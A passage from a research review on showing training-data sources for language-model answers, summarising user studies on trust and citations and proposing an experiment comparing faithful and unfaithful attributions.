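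Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant said a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". That belief would have been false for Theta's links. The same display can therefore help someone judge an answer and mislead them about where it came from. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, rejected the idea that ChatGPT could explain how it reached its answers.

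### Telling people about training data

The experiments with citations and links used web pages found for each answer, not training sources. Earlier research on how people react to training data mostly describes whole datasets. It also studies systems that classify people or images, and measures what people say about trust, not whether they make better decisions.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, showed 27 people descriptions of the training data behind four systems. The descriptions covered how developers had collected the data, which groups of people it included and what problems it had. They revealed obvious problems, such as small samples and an imbalance between groups, in the data for a system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions. The data for a university admissions system and one that identifies speakers looked reasonably balanced.

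On a scale from 6 to 42, the median trust score was 26.5 for the systems with obvious problems and 31.0 for the others. Participants apparently paid attention to what the descriptions contained. But the researchers always paired the same systems with the same kind of data, so people may instead have been warier of a computer that recommends bail decisions. The study also had no comparison group without descriptions.

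Of the 27 people interviewed, 22 said that a description's content affected their trust. The other five trusted the systems more just because a description existed, which they took as a sign of openness. One of the 22 pointed out that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs".

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested what happens when training data look good but the system performs badly. They told 430 participants about a program that supposedly recognised emotions in photographs. Half saw a sample of its training photographs with correct labels, and half saw a sample in which every second label was wrong. Some participants then saw the program classify four faces. In one version, it classified both White faces correctly and both Black faces incorrectly.

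Correct labels made the training data seem more credible, and people who found the data credible trusted the program more. Among participants who had not seen the program work, those who found the data more credible rated the program's competence and reliability at about 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who found the data less credible. This difference almost disappeared after participants saw the program's racial bias, but those who found the data credible were still more willing to follow the program's judgement.

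There was no program. The researchers had written the results themselves, so the training photographs had not affected them. The photographs still influenced how willing participants said they were to rely on the results. A company could have the same effect by displaying an impressive training source that did not contribute to an answer.

#### What users and developers want

People who use AI systems may not be interested in training sources. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health care and recruitment. None had heard of training data attribution. The users among them generally had little interest in training data, and their main difficulty was knowing how much to trust the system. For developers, however, the data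 were the main thing they could change when a model made mistakes.

The researchers then surveyed 31 people who had built models, asking them to investigate errors in a bird classifier and a credit-scoring system. Participants could choose to see between one and ten influential training examples. They chose ten about 64 per cent of the time, and nobody chose just one. They disagreed on what "influential" should mean. Some wanted to know the effect of removing an example, others the effect of changing its label or giving it more weight.

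These results support the developers' case for attribution better than the readers'. But only four of the ten interviewees were users rather than developers, and Nguyen and colleagues found them through personal contacts. Someone who has no interest in a recruitment chatbot's dataset might still want to know where a model learned the date of a lighthouse. The survey also recorded which examples people preferred to see but did not test whether the examples helped them fix the model.

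Later research has not settled whether seeing a model's training sources helps readers judge its answers. The University of Manitoba lists a 2023 workshop paper by Anik and Bunt on the negative consequences of explaining training datasets. But the newer experiments on whether people judge answers better have used retrieved pages and web links rather than training sources.

### Comparing faithful and unfaithful attributions

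No published study appears to have compared how well readers judge a model's answers when given faithful and unfaithful attributions to training sources. The outcome is hard to predict because a faithful attribution could help readers catch errors or make errors harder to notice.

Showing readers the sources of a model's answers could help if the model learned its mistakes from less reliable places. Suppose readers have a confidence of 85 in an answer when they see an encyclopedia as its source and 60 when they see a forum, and the model learned 80 per cent of its right answers from encyclopedias and 80 per cent of its wrong ones from forums. Readers would then be more confident, on average, in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

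| Source shown | Average confidence in right answers | Average confidence in wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real one | 80 | 65 | 15 |
| An encyclopedia every time | 85 | 85 | 0 |

In this case, faithful attributions would help even readers who didn't care how the model worked. If the model always cited a reputable source instead, readers would lose the information that helped them. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that many errors are guesses with no mistaken document behind them, which would make the advantage smaller.

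A faithful attribution could also make an error more convincing. If the Harrow Ness forum had the wrong year, its posts would repeat the mistake, but readers could catch it from an unfaithful display that included the encyclopedia article. This matters most for readers who open the documents, since those who look only at source names would benefit more from seeing the forum than the encyclopedia.

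Researchers could test this by extending the experiment proposed for the reputation hypothesis, in which a small model learns facts planted at random in a forum or an encyclopedia:

1. Plant obscure real facts instead of invented ones, and alter some of them so that they are false. Retrain without the planted documents to confirm that they taught the model its answers.
2. Show readers the model's answers with no source, with the real source, with a different document that agrees, or with an independent document that may disagree. Assign the displays at random.
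3. Tell a random half of the readers to open the documents, so that checking is no longer their own choice.
4. Ask readers how confident they are that each answer is right, and separately how confident they are that the model learned it from the document shown.

Placing facts at random would separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of reputation. To reproduce the advantage in the table, the researchers would need a second version with more of the false facts in the forum. They could then measure how much readers gain from real sources when reputation is a useful guide, and how much they lose when it isn't.

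The last question would test whether readers assume that any list of training documents shows where the answer came from, despite disclaimers like the one in OLMoTrace's paper.
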